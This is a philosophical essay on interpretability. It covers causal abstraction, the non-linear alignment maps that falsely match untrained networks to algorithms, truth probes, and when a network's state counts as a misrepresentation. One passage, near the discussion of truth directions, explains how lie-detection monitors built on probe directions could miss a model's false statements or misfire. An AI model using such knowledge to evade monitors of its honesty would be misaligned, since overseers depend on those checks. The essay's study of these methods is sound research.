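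IIA for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, as in the original study, but was close to perfect in all three layers with the RevNet. Which layers seem to encode the comparisons therefore depends on the kind of map.

They then applied the RevNet to networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50%, but the most complex map reached over 80% for the two comparisons in the first layer. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

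A related task gives a clearer test, because there the researchers chose which algorithm the network would follow. The input consists of three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms solve it:

- And-Or-And computes whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, then checks whether either is true.
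- And-Or computes whether pair 2 matches and whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, then checks whether both are true.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of And-Or-And in particular neurons of its second layer. From that layer on, rotations gave a perfect match with And-Or-And but an IIA of only about 75% for And-Or. A network trained to follow And-Or gave the reverse result, with about 65% for the wrong algorithm. With the RevNet, these differences almost disappeared for the first network and vanished for the second, so a researcher who used only the RevNet couldn't have told which algorithm either network was following. (Rotations had an advantage here, because a variable with its own neurons is already in a linear form.)

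### Name prediction in Pythia

The most striking results come from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from many stages of training. The task was again to supply the name that hasn't been repeated in a sentence like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the repeated name came first or second. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in half the dimensions of each model's middle layer.

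Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task. But with a RevNet as the map, IIA was 100% for all four model sizes when the weights were random and the models couldn't do the task. The RevNet could also match the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters to the algorithm, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activation vectors of such small models come to point in similar directions, which makes the information in them harder to reach.

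The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained Pythia model preserves the sentence and can produce either name, and the RevNet supplied whatever else was needed to match the model to the algorithm.

The complexity of the map that was necessary fell during training. The 410-million model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps:

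| Alignment map | IIA during the training of Pythia 410M |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | Near-perfect at every stage, including random weights |
| RevNet with 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

IIA with a rotation roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task, as one would expect if training gradually builds the variable into the network in a linear form. The authors share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task too.

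### Which maps were hard to learn

Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the necessary interventions, and that even RevNets with many layers couldn't learn them. This fits the results for one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer directly from that copy and the other three objects, but not the results for the two comparisons or most of those for Pythia.

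For this algorithm, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Even on its training patches, the RevNet never got above 55% when there were 1.28 million of them, although it reached over 99% when there were only 1,000. It was probably too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

The information was still in the network. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activation vector. In the third layer, however, the smallest distance they found between inputs that agreed on both comparisons was about 0.0003, against 0.015 for inputs that didn't. A trained network seems to give similar activation vectors to inputs that differ only in ways the task ignores, so a map has to magnify tiny differences to recover which object came first.

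So the theorem's guarantee can be of little practical use even when its assumption about distinct inputs seems to hold. This only slightly reassures researchers, because the easily learned maps include some for networks that can't do the task at all.

### Restricting the maps

The theorem also creates a problem for claims about representation. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a network's units get their content from any algorithm the network implements. If that is right and every network implements every algorithm, the units represent far too much. For example, a Pythia model with random weights would represent which name a sentence repeats.

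The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps, and several of the results above support it. Rotations identified the right algorithm when the researchers knew which one it was, and they fit Pythia well only after it had learned the task. An older argument for linear maps is that the next layer can easily read a weighted sum.

Linear maps also give the expected verdict on the odd circuit from Geiger and colleagues' paper, in which D₁ holds the first comparison but the output copies D₂, which computes the answer directly from the inputs. It implements the equality algorithm only if we may define B₂ as same(D₁, D₂). Suppose that D₁ and D₂ are units in a network that answers "same" when D₂ is above a threshold t. With a linear map, D₂ after a patch is the sum of a term from the coordinate for B₁ and a term from the coordinate for B₂. Let p₁ and p₀ be values of the first term for inputs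 where B₁ is 1 and 0, and let q₁ and q₀ be the same for B₂. To match the algorithm, we need

p₁ + q₁ > t and p₀ + q₀ > t

p₁ + q₀ < t and p₀ + q₁ < t

Adding the inequalities in the first line gives p₁ + p₀ + q₁ + q₀ > 2t, and adding those in the second gives p₁ + p₀ + q₁ + q₀ < 2t. These results contradict each other, so no linear map can match this circuit to the algorithm.

Restricting the maps to linear ones is hard to justify in general, because the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity and networks are non-linear functions. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

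The first risk is more serious the more common non-linear encodings are. Besides the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues cite language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation can still isolate the two dimensions that contain the circle, and patching both at once changes the day. Olah and Jermyn accordingly count a feature as linear if it behaves linearly under addition and scaling, however many dimensions it takes up. White and colleagues provide stronger evidence for non-linear encodings. They found that non-linear probes recovered the syntactic structure of sentences better than linear ones, though this doesn't show whether the model uses the structure in that form.

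Linearity doesn't rule out every false match either. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map links features that have no causal connection in the network, and so finds a "parasitic" feature that only imitates the variable in the hypothesis. In one of its tests, a more expressive map increased the risk of finding such false links, including one through which a subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more expressive maps, together with harder tasks, when simple methods fail. It notes that finding a parasitic feature doesn't show that the real one is absent, since the network might represent the real one non-linearly.

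Geiger and colleagues mention other ways to restrict the maps. One could require the parts of the system to be "natural" in some philosophical sense, or settle what the internal states represent on independent grounds and accept only algorithms that fit. The second option would reverse their proposal, which derives content from the algorithm. The theory starts from the view that a good causal explanation shows how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. A match under an unrestricted map already does that for every patch it covers, so both options would need support from something other than this view.

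### Requiring the match to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. In their minimal sense of "implement", a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. They even find the proof useful, because it is in effect a recipe for controlling the network through the variables of any suitable algorithm. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains the network's behaviour.

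Their reason is that we test a network on a small sample of inputs, but usually want an explanation that also covers what it will do on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect her to be able to do the task with arrows in place of the faces. If she can't, her internal state represented at most sameness among things like faces, not sameness in general.

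The odd circuit shows how an algorithm can fit every input and still lead to wrong expectations. Suppose a fault fixes the first comparison at "same". In a system built like the original algorithm, B₁ would always be 1, and the answer would be wrong whenever the first pair differs. In the odd circuit, D₁ would always be 1, but the answers would stay correct because the output depends only on D₂. The theory can describe this because the map defines B₂ as same(D₁, D₂), so a change to D₁ alone counts as a change to both B₁ and B₂, and the two changes cancel. But someone who knew only that the circuit implements the algorithm would probably have predicted errors.

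Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that the right kind of match helps with prediction. Using only linear maps, Huang and colleagues found variables in language models and used them to predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task. An altered version of the price-tagging task, for example, might give the prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they had fitted the new input into the algorithm they already used. This supports the link between implementation and prediction for linear maps, but it can't show whether a non-linear map that scores equally well would be as useful for prediction.

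In Sutter and colleagues' main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When they used separate sets of names in an appendix experiment, the RevNet no longer found a match in the model with random weights. In the trained model, the RevNet still matched perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore exposed the false match without restricting the map. Wu and colleagues' transfer tests also exposed accidental linear matches in an untrained network.

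But some false matches carry over to new inputs. In the equality task the objects are random vectors, so the test patches contain objects absent from the map's training data, and the map still reached over 80% on untrained networks. The RevNets that matched a network to the wrong one of two algorithms also passed a test on new patches. A useful test therefore needs inputs of a different kind from the training inputs, and there is no general rule for how different they must be. Geiger and colleagues think the right limits on maps may vary with the type of system and the task.

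Requiring a map to generalise and requiring it to be linear lead to the same verdict in most of these cases. The verdicts differ if a non-linear map keeps working on very different inputs. Someone who insists on linearity would have to reject that match, whereas Geiger and colleagues could accept it as a good explanation. Their view is easier to defend, because linearity matters mainly as a sign that the network itself can use the information, and successful prediction is more direct evidence of that.

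### Several algorithms for one network

Even a good match between a network and an algorithm may not be unique. Méloux and colleagues argued in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can match the same network, and that a single algorithm can match different subspaces of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a given network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an exact transformation guarantees that the network and the algorithm agree under matching interventions, but it doesn't tell us where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Constructive abstraction does assign each variable a location, but only relative to the alignment the researcher has chosen.

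Some of this is harmless, because one algorithm may be a coarser description of another, and a network may hold two copies of a variable.

The conflict between And-Or-And and And-Or is more serious, because neither is a coarser version of the other. Suppose that pair 2 matches and the other pairs don't. Both of And-Or-And's variables are then 0, as they would be if no pair matched. And-Or distinguishes these two cases, since its variable for pair 2 is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If we patch And-Or's other variable from an input where pair 1 matches, the answer should change to "yes" in the first case and remain "no" in the second. A layer that held only And-Or-And's variables couldn't produce both results, because its activations would be the same in both cases.

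A RevNet that matches And-Or to a network trained to follow And-Or-And must therefore be using leftover information about the inputs. This suggests a way to choose between two algorithms that both score well. The researcher can look for patches on which their predictions differ, and check whether the network's response depends on information it normally uses. If no experiment distinguishes the algorithms, she would do better to report all of them than to choose the one she thought of first.

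### Two inputs that always agree

A last objection applies even to simple maps. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. A middle unit copies x₁, and the output copies the middle unit, so x₂ has no effect. In all the data, x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1.

Suppose an algorithm has three variables in a row, where Y₂ copies Y₁ and the answer Y₃ copies Y₂. We match Y₁ to x₂, Y₂ to the middle unit and Y₃ to the output. On the input (0, 0), every variable and unit is 0. If we set the middle unit to 1, the output becomes 1, just as Y₃ does when we set Y₂ to 1. The algorithm and the network also agree on (1, 1), so the algorithm passes every test on these inputs. Yet under this match the cause of the output is x₂, when the real cause is x₁. The mistake shows only on an input like (1, 0), where the algorithm gives 0 and the network gives 1.

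One could reply that the algorithm is fine if we add the condition that x₁ = x₂, because every explanation depends on some assumption about the inputs. Whatever inputs we have tested, a second network could behave identically on all of them and differently on the next. The condition does make the algorithm's predictions correct, but the explanation still gives the wrong cause, and an explanation of a mechanism is supposed to get the cause right.

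In this small network, the problem is easy to fix. The experimenter can set x₂ to 1 while leaving x₁ at 0, and she will see that nothing else changes. With a language model, she needs inputs in which the two properties differ, such as "the boy with the keys", where the subject is singular and the last noun before the verb is plural. If every test sentence resembles "the boy with the key", the two nouns always have the same number, and she could find a match for the subject's number in a model that uses only the last noun's.

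Some properties may always occur together in natural inputs. Harding suggests that there may be no fact about which of two such properties the activations represent. This suggestion needs care in the case of the two-input network, because the wiring distinguishes x₁ from x₂ even though the data never do.

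## Which property is represented, and what makes an error an error

When the subject and the last noun before the verb have the same grammatical number in every test sentence, their labels are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Philosophers call this a problem of determinate content. The activations carry information that the network uses, but it isn't clear which property that information is about. This also makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake, because a state may be wrong about one property and right about another.

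### Two properties that always agree

If the subject's number (Z) and the last noun's number (Y) agree on every input in the task, every probe predicts both with the same loss. An edit that makes the probes' predictions of Z less certain makes their predictions of Y equally uncertain, and an edit that corrects one corrects the other. So any evidence for Information, Use and Misrepresentation supports both properties equally.

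Harding's control condition doesn't help here. It requires an ablation of Z to leave predictions about Y almost unchanged, but the same probes predict both properties, so they can't become less certain about Z without becoming less certain about Y. If the researcher lists Y among the properties to protect, no edit counts as a true ablation of Z. If she doesn't, both properties can pass the test.

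Properties that nearly always agree are also hard to tell apart with a probe. Suppose the subject and the last noun have the same number in 950 sentences out of 1,000, and each is singular half the time. A probe that always gives the subject's correct number a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of only 0.35 bits when scored on the last noun's number. The activations therefore carry at least 0.65 bits about the last noun's number, but only because it usually matches the subject's.

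Harding suggests running the interventions on inputs that separate the two properties, such as the 50 sentences like "the boy with the keys". She also suggests randomly editing the activations and comparing how the predictions for each property change, to see how closely the information about the two is linked. (But if the probes were trained on nearly identical labels, their predictions may change together just because the probes are nearly identical.) She accepts that the content may be "genuinely indeterminate" where no edit can separate the two.

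When two properties are correlated, it is not always indeterminate which one is represented. Harding points out that correlated properties can have different vehicles, and uncorrelated properties can share one. In the network with two inputs that always agree, for example, the wiring determines which input matters. The difficult cases are those in which a single state would have to carry both contents.

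In Othello, players never remove discs from the board, so apart from the four central squares, which are occupied from the start, a square is occupied exactly when its name has appeared in the list of moves. A state in Othello-GPT could therefore mean "F5 is occupied", which is about the board, or "F5 has appeared in the list", which is about the text. No list of moves makes one true and the other false. But the two contents suggest different uses. Avoiding a repeated move requires only the list, while working out which discs a move traps requires knowing which squares are occupied. When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's activations to make a square empty, its predictions almost perfectly matched the legal moves on the altered board. This favours the content about the board if a state's causal role helps to fix its content.

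So Harding's verdict of indeterminacy is premature if the network uses the state in a way that suits one property better. If the two properties would have the same consequences throughout the task, her verdict seems right, and the indeterminacy matters little because both descriptions give the same predictions within the task.

Separating the properties with new inputs also depends on an assumption. Suppose the probes decode "singular" from the activations for "the boy with the keys". The state seems to represent the subject's number, but it could instead represent the last noun's number and be wrong about these 50 sentences. On the second reading, it would still be right 95% of the time, which is more often than many states that researchers call representations. We reject that reading because of the task, not the correlations. The verb has to agree with the subject, so information about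 the subject explains how the network succeeds.

### The case of truth

Truth is a harder case, because there are several properties that usually go along with it. Researchers have looked for directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of detecting lies. But such a direction might instead track whether people commonly assert a statement, or whether its words are probable in ordinary text. Some examples show how these can differ:

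| Statement | True | Commonly asserted | Probable in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | No | No |
| Bats are blind. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The 1,000th prime number is 7,919. | Yes | No | No |
| The moon is made of green cheese. | No | No | Yes |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could learn any of the three properties.

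As Williams and colleagues recount, Burns and colleagues in 2022 and Azaria and Mitchell in 2023 used different probing methods to decode the truth of statements from a model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell described their project as extracting the model's "internal belief". Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these probes often learned features that correlated with truth in the training set but didn't generalise well to other statements. Such a probe shows that the activations carry information about truth for one collection of statements, but not that the model represents truth in general.

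Marks and Tegmark responded in 2023 with new datasets to test generalisation. They also edited activations along the directions they had found with their probes, and the models then treated false statements as true and vice versa. This is evidence of Use and also meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test for inducing errors.

This doesn't show that the directions represent truth. If a model usually affirms what people commonly assert, moving a statement's activations along a "commonly asserted" direction would also make the model treat the statement as true. Researchers need to try the edits on statements like the last three in the table, where the candidate properties differ.

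Even those statements might not settle which property the direction represents. Suppose it gives a high reading for "Bats are blind" and a low one for the statement about the 1,000th prime. "Commonly asserted" then fits the readings better than "true". But when people believe a falsehood about bats because they often hear it, we say they are wrong about bats, not that their belief is about what is commonly asserted. Perhaps the model has a representation of truth that is wrong in the same way.

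An experimenter could apply Harding's correct intervention here by moving the activations for "Bats are blind" towards "false" and checking whether the output improves. It probably will if the task is to answer questions truthfully, but the same edit could make the output worse if the task is to continue an ordinary web page that repeats popular beliefs. So whether the original value was a misrepresentation depends on what the model is supposed to do.

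Which property a direction represents matters for lie detection, which Williams and colleagues describe as looking for mismatches between a model's beliefs and its outputs. A monitor that uses a direction representing what is commonly asserted, rather than what is true, might raise an alarm when a model correctly says that bats can see. It might also fail to flag a model that repeats the myth that bats are blind, even though the model's activations elsewhere contain the right answer.

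### What a network is supposed to do

Shea's task functions are one way to say what a system is supposed to do without relying on anyone's opinion. They are robust behaviours that selection or learning has stabilised. In one of Shea's examples, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. If the squirrel keeps doing this because it has led to food, reaching the feeder is a task function, and a state that sends the squirrel the wrong way is incorrect relative to that function.

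This approach doesn't always give a single answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a perceptual state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving objects and evolved because it helped toads catch flies. If its content is "fly", a toad that snaps at a moving dot on a screen has misrepresented the dot. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the content is "small, dark, moving object", in which case the state is correct and the toad is merely in an unhelpful environment. The toad's history and behavior are the same on both views, which differ over which property the state represents and therefore over whether there was an error.

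Machine learning might seem to be an easier case than biology, since developers write down the quantity that training optimises. But each stage of a language model's training, and each task that a user sets in a prompt, could give a different verdict on a state that reads "true" for "Bats are blind":

- Pre-training rewards predicting text. If 60% of the relevant passages describe bats as blind, the model minimises its loss by giving "blind" a probability of 0.6, however well bats see. A state that helps it do this is serving its function.
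- Tuning rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. If the raters check facts, the same state leads to a bad answer. If they share the myth, it leads to a good one.
- In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, doesn't change the weights at all. The examples might label statements by what an encyclopaedia says or by what most people believe.

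Harding says it is unclear whether in-context learning counts as a stabilising process. If it doesn't, the tasks users set in prompts may have no task function of their own, even though a model can clearly do well or badly at them. If it does, the standard of correctness can change from one prompt to the next. She adds that selection also acts on whole populations of models, because less successful ones soon fall out of use. This introduces another standard that depends on what users want.

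Goldstein and Levinstein think that training gives language models the right kind of history for representation. Training keeps weights that reduce the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that improve fitness. Changes to weights aren't random, unlike mutations, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason for that difference to matter, because both processes have a clear goal. They respond to the objection that the goal is only to predict words by arguing that representing the world can be a means to that end. For example, a model with some grasp of physics will be better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook.

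This is a good answer to the claim that prediction can never select for representations of the world. But it doesn't show that prediction selects for representing what is true over what is commonly asserted. Tracking the truth reduces the loss only where texts tend to be true, and a model does better by tracking what people write when texts repeat a mistake.

Harding avoids the dispute by stipulating the task, but what counts as an error then depends partly on how that task measures good outputs. A researcher who scores outputs by their truth and one who scores them by their probability in web text can reach opposite verdicts about the same activation vector, so researchers should report the measure along with the result. Harding mentions a suggestion by Mollo and Millière that tuning encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world itself, which could give some standards of correctness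 a basis outside the researcher's choice.

### Errors that the system can detect

Some critics reject any appeal to history. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue in *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) that the past co-occurrence of a frog's neural activity with flies lies outside the frog, so it can't play a causal role when the frog acts. Only an outside observer could use that history to say what the activity is supposed to indicate. They follow the philosopher Mark Bickhard in requiring that the system itself be able, at least in principle, to detect when it has misapplied a representation. If you mistake a rope for a snake, you expect it to move or bite, and you can discover your mistake when it doesn't.

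They illustrate this with a small simulated network that has units for "salt" and "sugar". Each concept comes with predictions, such as that salt is white and tastes salty. Separate error units become active when a predicted property is missing or an unpredicted one is present, and their activity inhibits the concept. So if a white appearance activates "salt" but no salty taste follows, the error units can turn "salt" off.

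They say an ordinary feed-forward network doesn't represent anything by this standard. Suppose an image classifier calls a young face "old" because someone has painted wrinkles on it. For the network itself, this isn't a mistake, because it correctly indicated that wrinkles were present.

This would also rule out the explanation of BERT's error with "waltzes", unless some later part of BERT could detect that the word wasn't a verb. The verdict is less clear for a model that writes text one word at a time and takes its own earlier words as input, because it might register a conflict between what it has written and what comes next. A researcher could run a similar test on Othello-GPT when it has a false value for a square and the next move in the list would be legal only with the true value. The test would look for activations that respond to the conflict and restore the true value.

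Systems do differ in whether they can detect their errors, but requiring this ability for a system to make errors at all seems too strong. A frog that snaps at dots all its life still goes hungry because of how it responds to them, whether or not it ever discovers the mistake. The neuron's history also helps explain why the frog has it and why it is connected to the tongue, even if that history has no effect at the moment of the snap.

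The example of the painted wrinkles relies on choosing a content, "wrinkled", that makes the network's answer correct, and one can choose such a content for any mistake.

### An algorithm that fits the mistakes too

Geiger and colleagues turn this into a general problem for causal abstraction. Suppose a network almost perfectly matches the equality algorithm, which compares two pairs of objects and then compares the results. But for one pair of different faces, the network enters the state it normally enters for matching faces and then gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say the network misrepresents these faces as having the same expression.

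But there is another algorithm, identical to the first except that its variable for the second pair also takes the value "same" for this particular pair of faces. This second algorithm matches the network perfectly, including the mistake, so under the theory it is strictly the one the network implements. Its variable means something like "the faces match, or they are this particular pair", rather than just "the faces match". The network's state is correct about that, so it is no longer a misrepresentation.

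Suppose there are ten faces, and so 100 ordered pairs, and the network gets one of them wrong. If we patch the variable for the second pair from random source inputs, the simple algorithm predicts the network's output 99% of the time and the fitted one 100%. Interchange intervention accuracy therefore favours the fitted algorithm, but to say that the network made an error, we have to prefer the simple one.

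The fitted algorithm doesn't solve the equality task, but that doesn't rule it out as the right standard for judging the network's state. The task shows that the network's answer was wrong, and a wrong answer can come from a correct state that the network uses badly. On the fitted description, the network correctly registers a slightly odd property and wrongly relies on it to judge whether faces match. We would need a further reason to say that the state itself was in error.

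Geiger and colleagues offer three possible reasons. One, which they draw from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, is that the larger system containing the network may tend to correct answers it treats as mistakes, which makes the simple algorithm an ideal that the network moves towards. This works reasonably well while a network is learning from correct labels. But most deployed networks have fixed weights, so any correction has to come from users and developers. And if someone mislabelled the odd pair as "same" in the training data, further training would reinforce the mistake, making the fitted algorithm the ideal. Pre-training on text that says bats are blind would likewise reinforce that error.

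Their second reason is that the simple algorithm is, in some important sense, simpler. Whether this is enough to favour it depends on how much accuracy we are willing to give up. We can compare the two algorithms by description length, as Voita and Titov do for probes, by counting the bits needed to state each algorithm and then to record where the network departs from it. The fitted algorithm needs about 6.6 extra bits to specify one pair out of 100. With the simple algorithm, recording departures that occur 1% of the time takes about 0.08 bits per input. After about 80 inputs, the fitted algorithm is simpler in this sense, because its exception is short to state and the network repeats it every time.

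The result is different if the mistakes have no pattern. Suppose the inputs are photographs, of which there is an endless supply, and the network gets a scattered 1% of pairs wrong. The fitted algorithm now needs a list of exceptions, and specifying which 1% of the inputs belong on the list also takes about 0.08 bits per input, so the fitted algorithm saves no bits. The list doesn't cover new photographs either, so the fitted algorithm predicts what the network will do with them no better than the simple one does.

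The third reason is that simpler algorithms may be better for prediction. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that we usually want an explanation to cover inputs we haven't tried. They also note evidence that people and neural networks both tend to favour short descriptions when they learn, so a simple algorithm may resemble what the network learned. When mistakes are scattered, this is a good reason to say that the network compares expressions and sometimes gets the comparison wrong.

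Mistakes often have a pattern, though. Suppose the network outputs "same" whenever both mouths are open. An algorithm that compares mouths would then predict its outputs better than one that compares expressions, and it might be just as simple. By the standard of prediction, the network correctly represents whether the mouths match. That conclusion seems sensible if the network learned a shortcut in training.

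The property that best predicts a state doesn't always seem to be the one it represents. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look different because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. A theory that mentions the arrowheads predicts people's judgments better than one that mentions only length. Yet people who judge the lines to be unequal are wrong about length, not right about some mixture of length and arrowheads. This is presumably because vision helps us judge length in many other situations, and we use its results as information about length. So to identify what a state represents, we also need a view about what the state is for.

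Evidence about the network's internal workings can also help. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it first memorised its training examples, reaching 100% accuracy on them but low accuracy on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method, and it then removed the memorised answers. If a network still had both, and a memorised answer overrode the general method on one input, we would have more reason to describe that input as an exception to the general algorithm. A researcher could check whether the odd pair of faces passes through the same units as other pairs or through a separate route.

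To judge whether the truth direction represents "true" or "commonly asserted", we can look at which statements it gets wrong. If the errors are scattered, "true, with some errors" is the better description. If they are concentrated on popular misconceptions, "commonly asserted" will predict them better, and "true" remains plausible only if the model uses the direction as people use their beliefs.

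### Other lists of conditions

In 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for treating a state in a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the state should usually be right, its readings for related statements should fit together, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in a role appropriate for belief when producing text. Williams and colleagues report that Herrmann and Levinstein also say a state can meet these requirements to different degrees, and that the more fully it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like.

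Coherence is the most helpful criterion to add for separating truth from rival properties, such as being asserted by people or being probable in text. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, but people may assert neither "The 1,000th prime number is 7,919" nor its negation, and both may be improbable in text. Suppose a direction's readings, converted into probabilities, are 0.9 for a statement and 0.8 for its negation, which add up to 1.7 instead of 1. The direction could still meet Harding's criteria for representing truth if probes were successful enough and edits had the expected effects, but it would be a poor candidate for belief.

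Uniformity matters in a similar way for the early truth probes. A direction might separate true from false statements about cities but fail on other subjects. It could then pass Harding's tests for a task limited to cities, but it would be a poor general representation of truth. The accuracy requirement still allows misrepresentation, because a state can be right most of the time and wrong in particular cases, such as bats.

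Yetman thinks accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be suitable conditions for belief but not for representation in general. He proposes four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for representation. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

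This list does not include a task. Yetman argues that a map of Toronto should help to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A claim that holds only relative to one task loses that generality. He calls behaviour "robust" if it would survive small changes in conditions, including changes that the system never encounters. So a truth direction that stopped working when someone reworded the prompt could pass Harding's tests on the original wording but fail Yetman's.

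This also affects properties that always agree in the data. Whether the network's behaviour depends robustly on the subject is partly a matter of what it would do with "the boy with the keys", even if nobody has ever given it that sentence. Harding's tests miss this if the task doesn't include such a sentence. Yetman's account, however, covers errors less fully. It doesn't include misrepresentation, so a state that could never be wrong, such as the adder's unit that always holds the right sum, would still qualify as a representation. One of his reasons is that knowledge is a representational state and can't be false. That isn't decisive, because the state that carries a piece of knowledge may be of a kind that is sometimes wrong, and when it is wrong we would call it a mistaken belief.

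Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions for representation, drawn from different philosophical theories. The conditions are that internal states carry information, have causal effects, take part in reasoning like that of ordinary psychology, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process.

Applying the condition on reasoning strictly would change many verdicts about which states count as representations. A state that tracks grammatical number changes the form of a verb, but it needn't play a part in anything like ordinary reasoning. The condition is better suited to beliefs than to most of what interpretability researchers study.

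Structure alone can't determine what a state represents. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. Yetman reports that the right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairs had been shuffled at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. It evidently used the relations between colours, but those relations fit the rotated codes as well as the real ones, so they can't settle which colour a state stands for. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a full theory has to combine structure with other conditions. For example, a photograph of one identical twin resembles both, but a causal theory can count it as representing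 the twin who stood in front of the camera.

Requiring a history of selection has its clearest effect on the false matches from causal abstraction. A language model with random weights hasn't been trained, so under this requirement it can't represent which name a sentence repeats, even when a powerful alignment map gives it a perfect score. The requirement is harder to apply to the small equality network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Its units have exactly the causal role that the algorithm describes, but nobody trained them, so they have no history of selection. Someone who accepts the requirement must either deny that these units represent whether two faces match or count the designers' choice of weights as a kind of selection.
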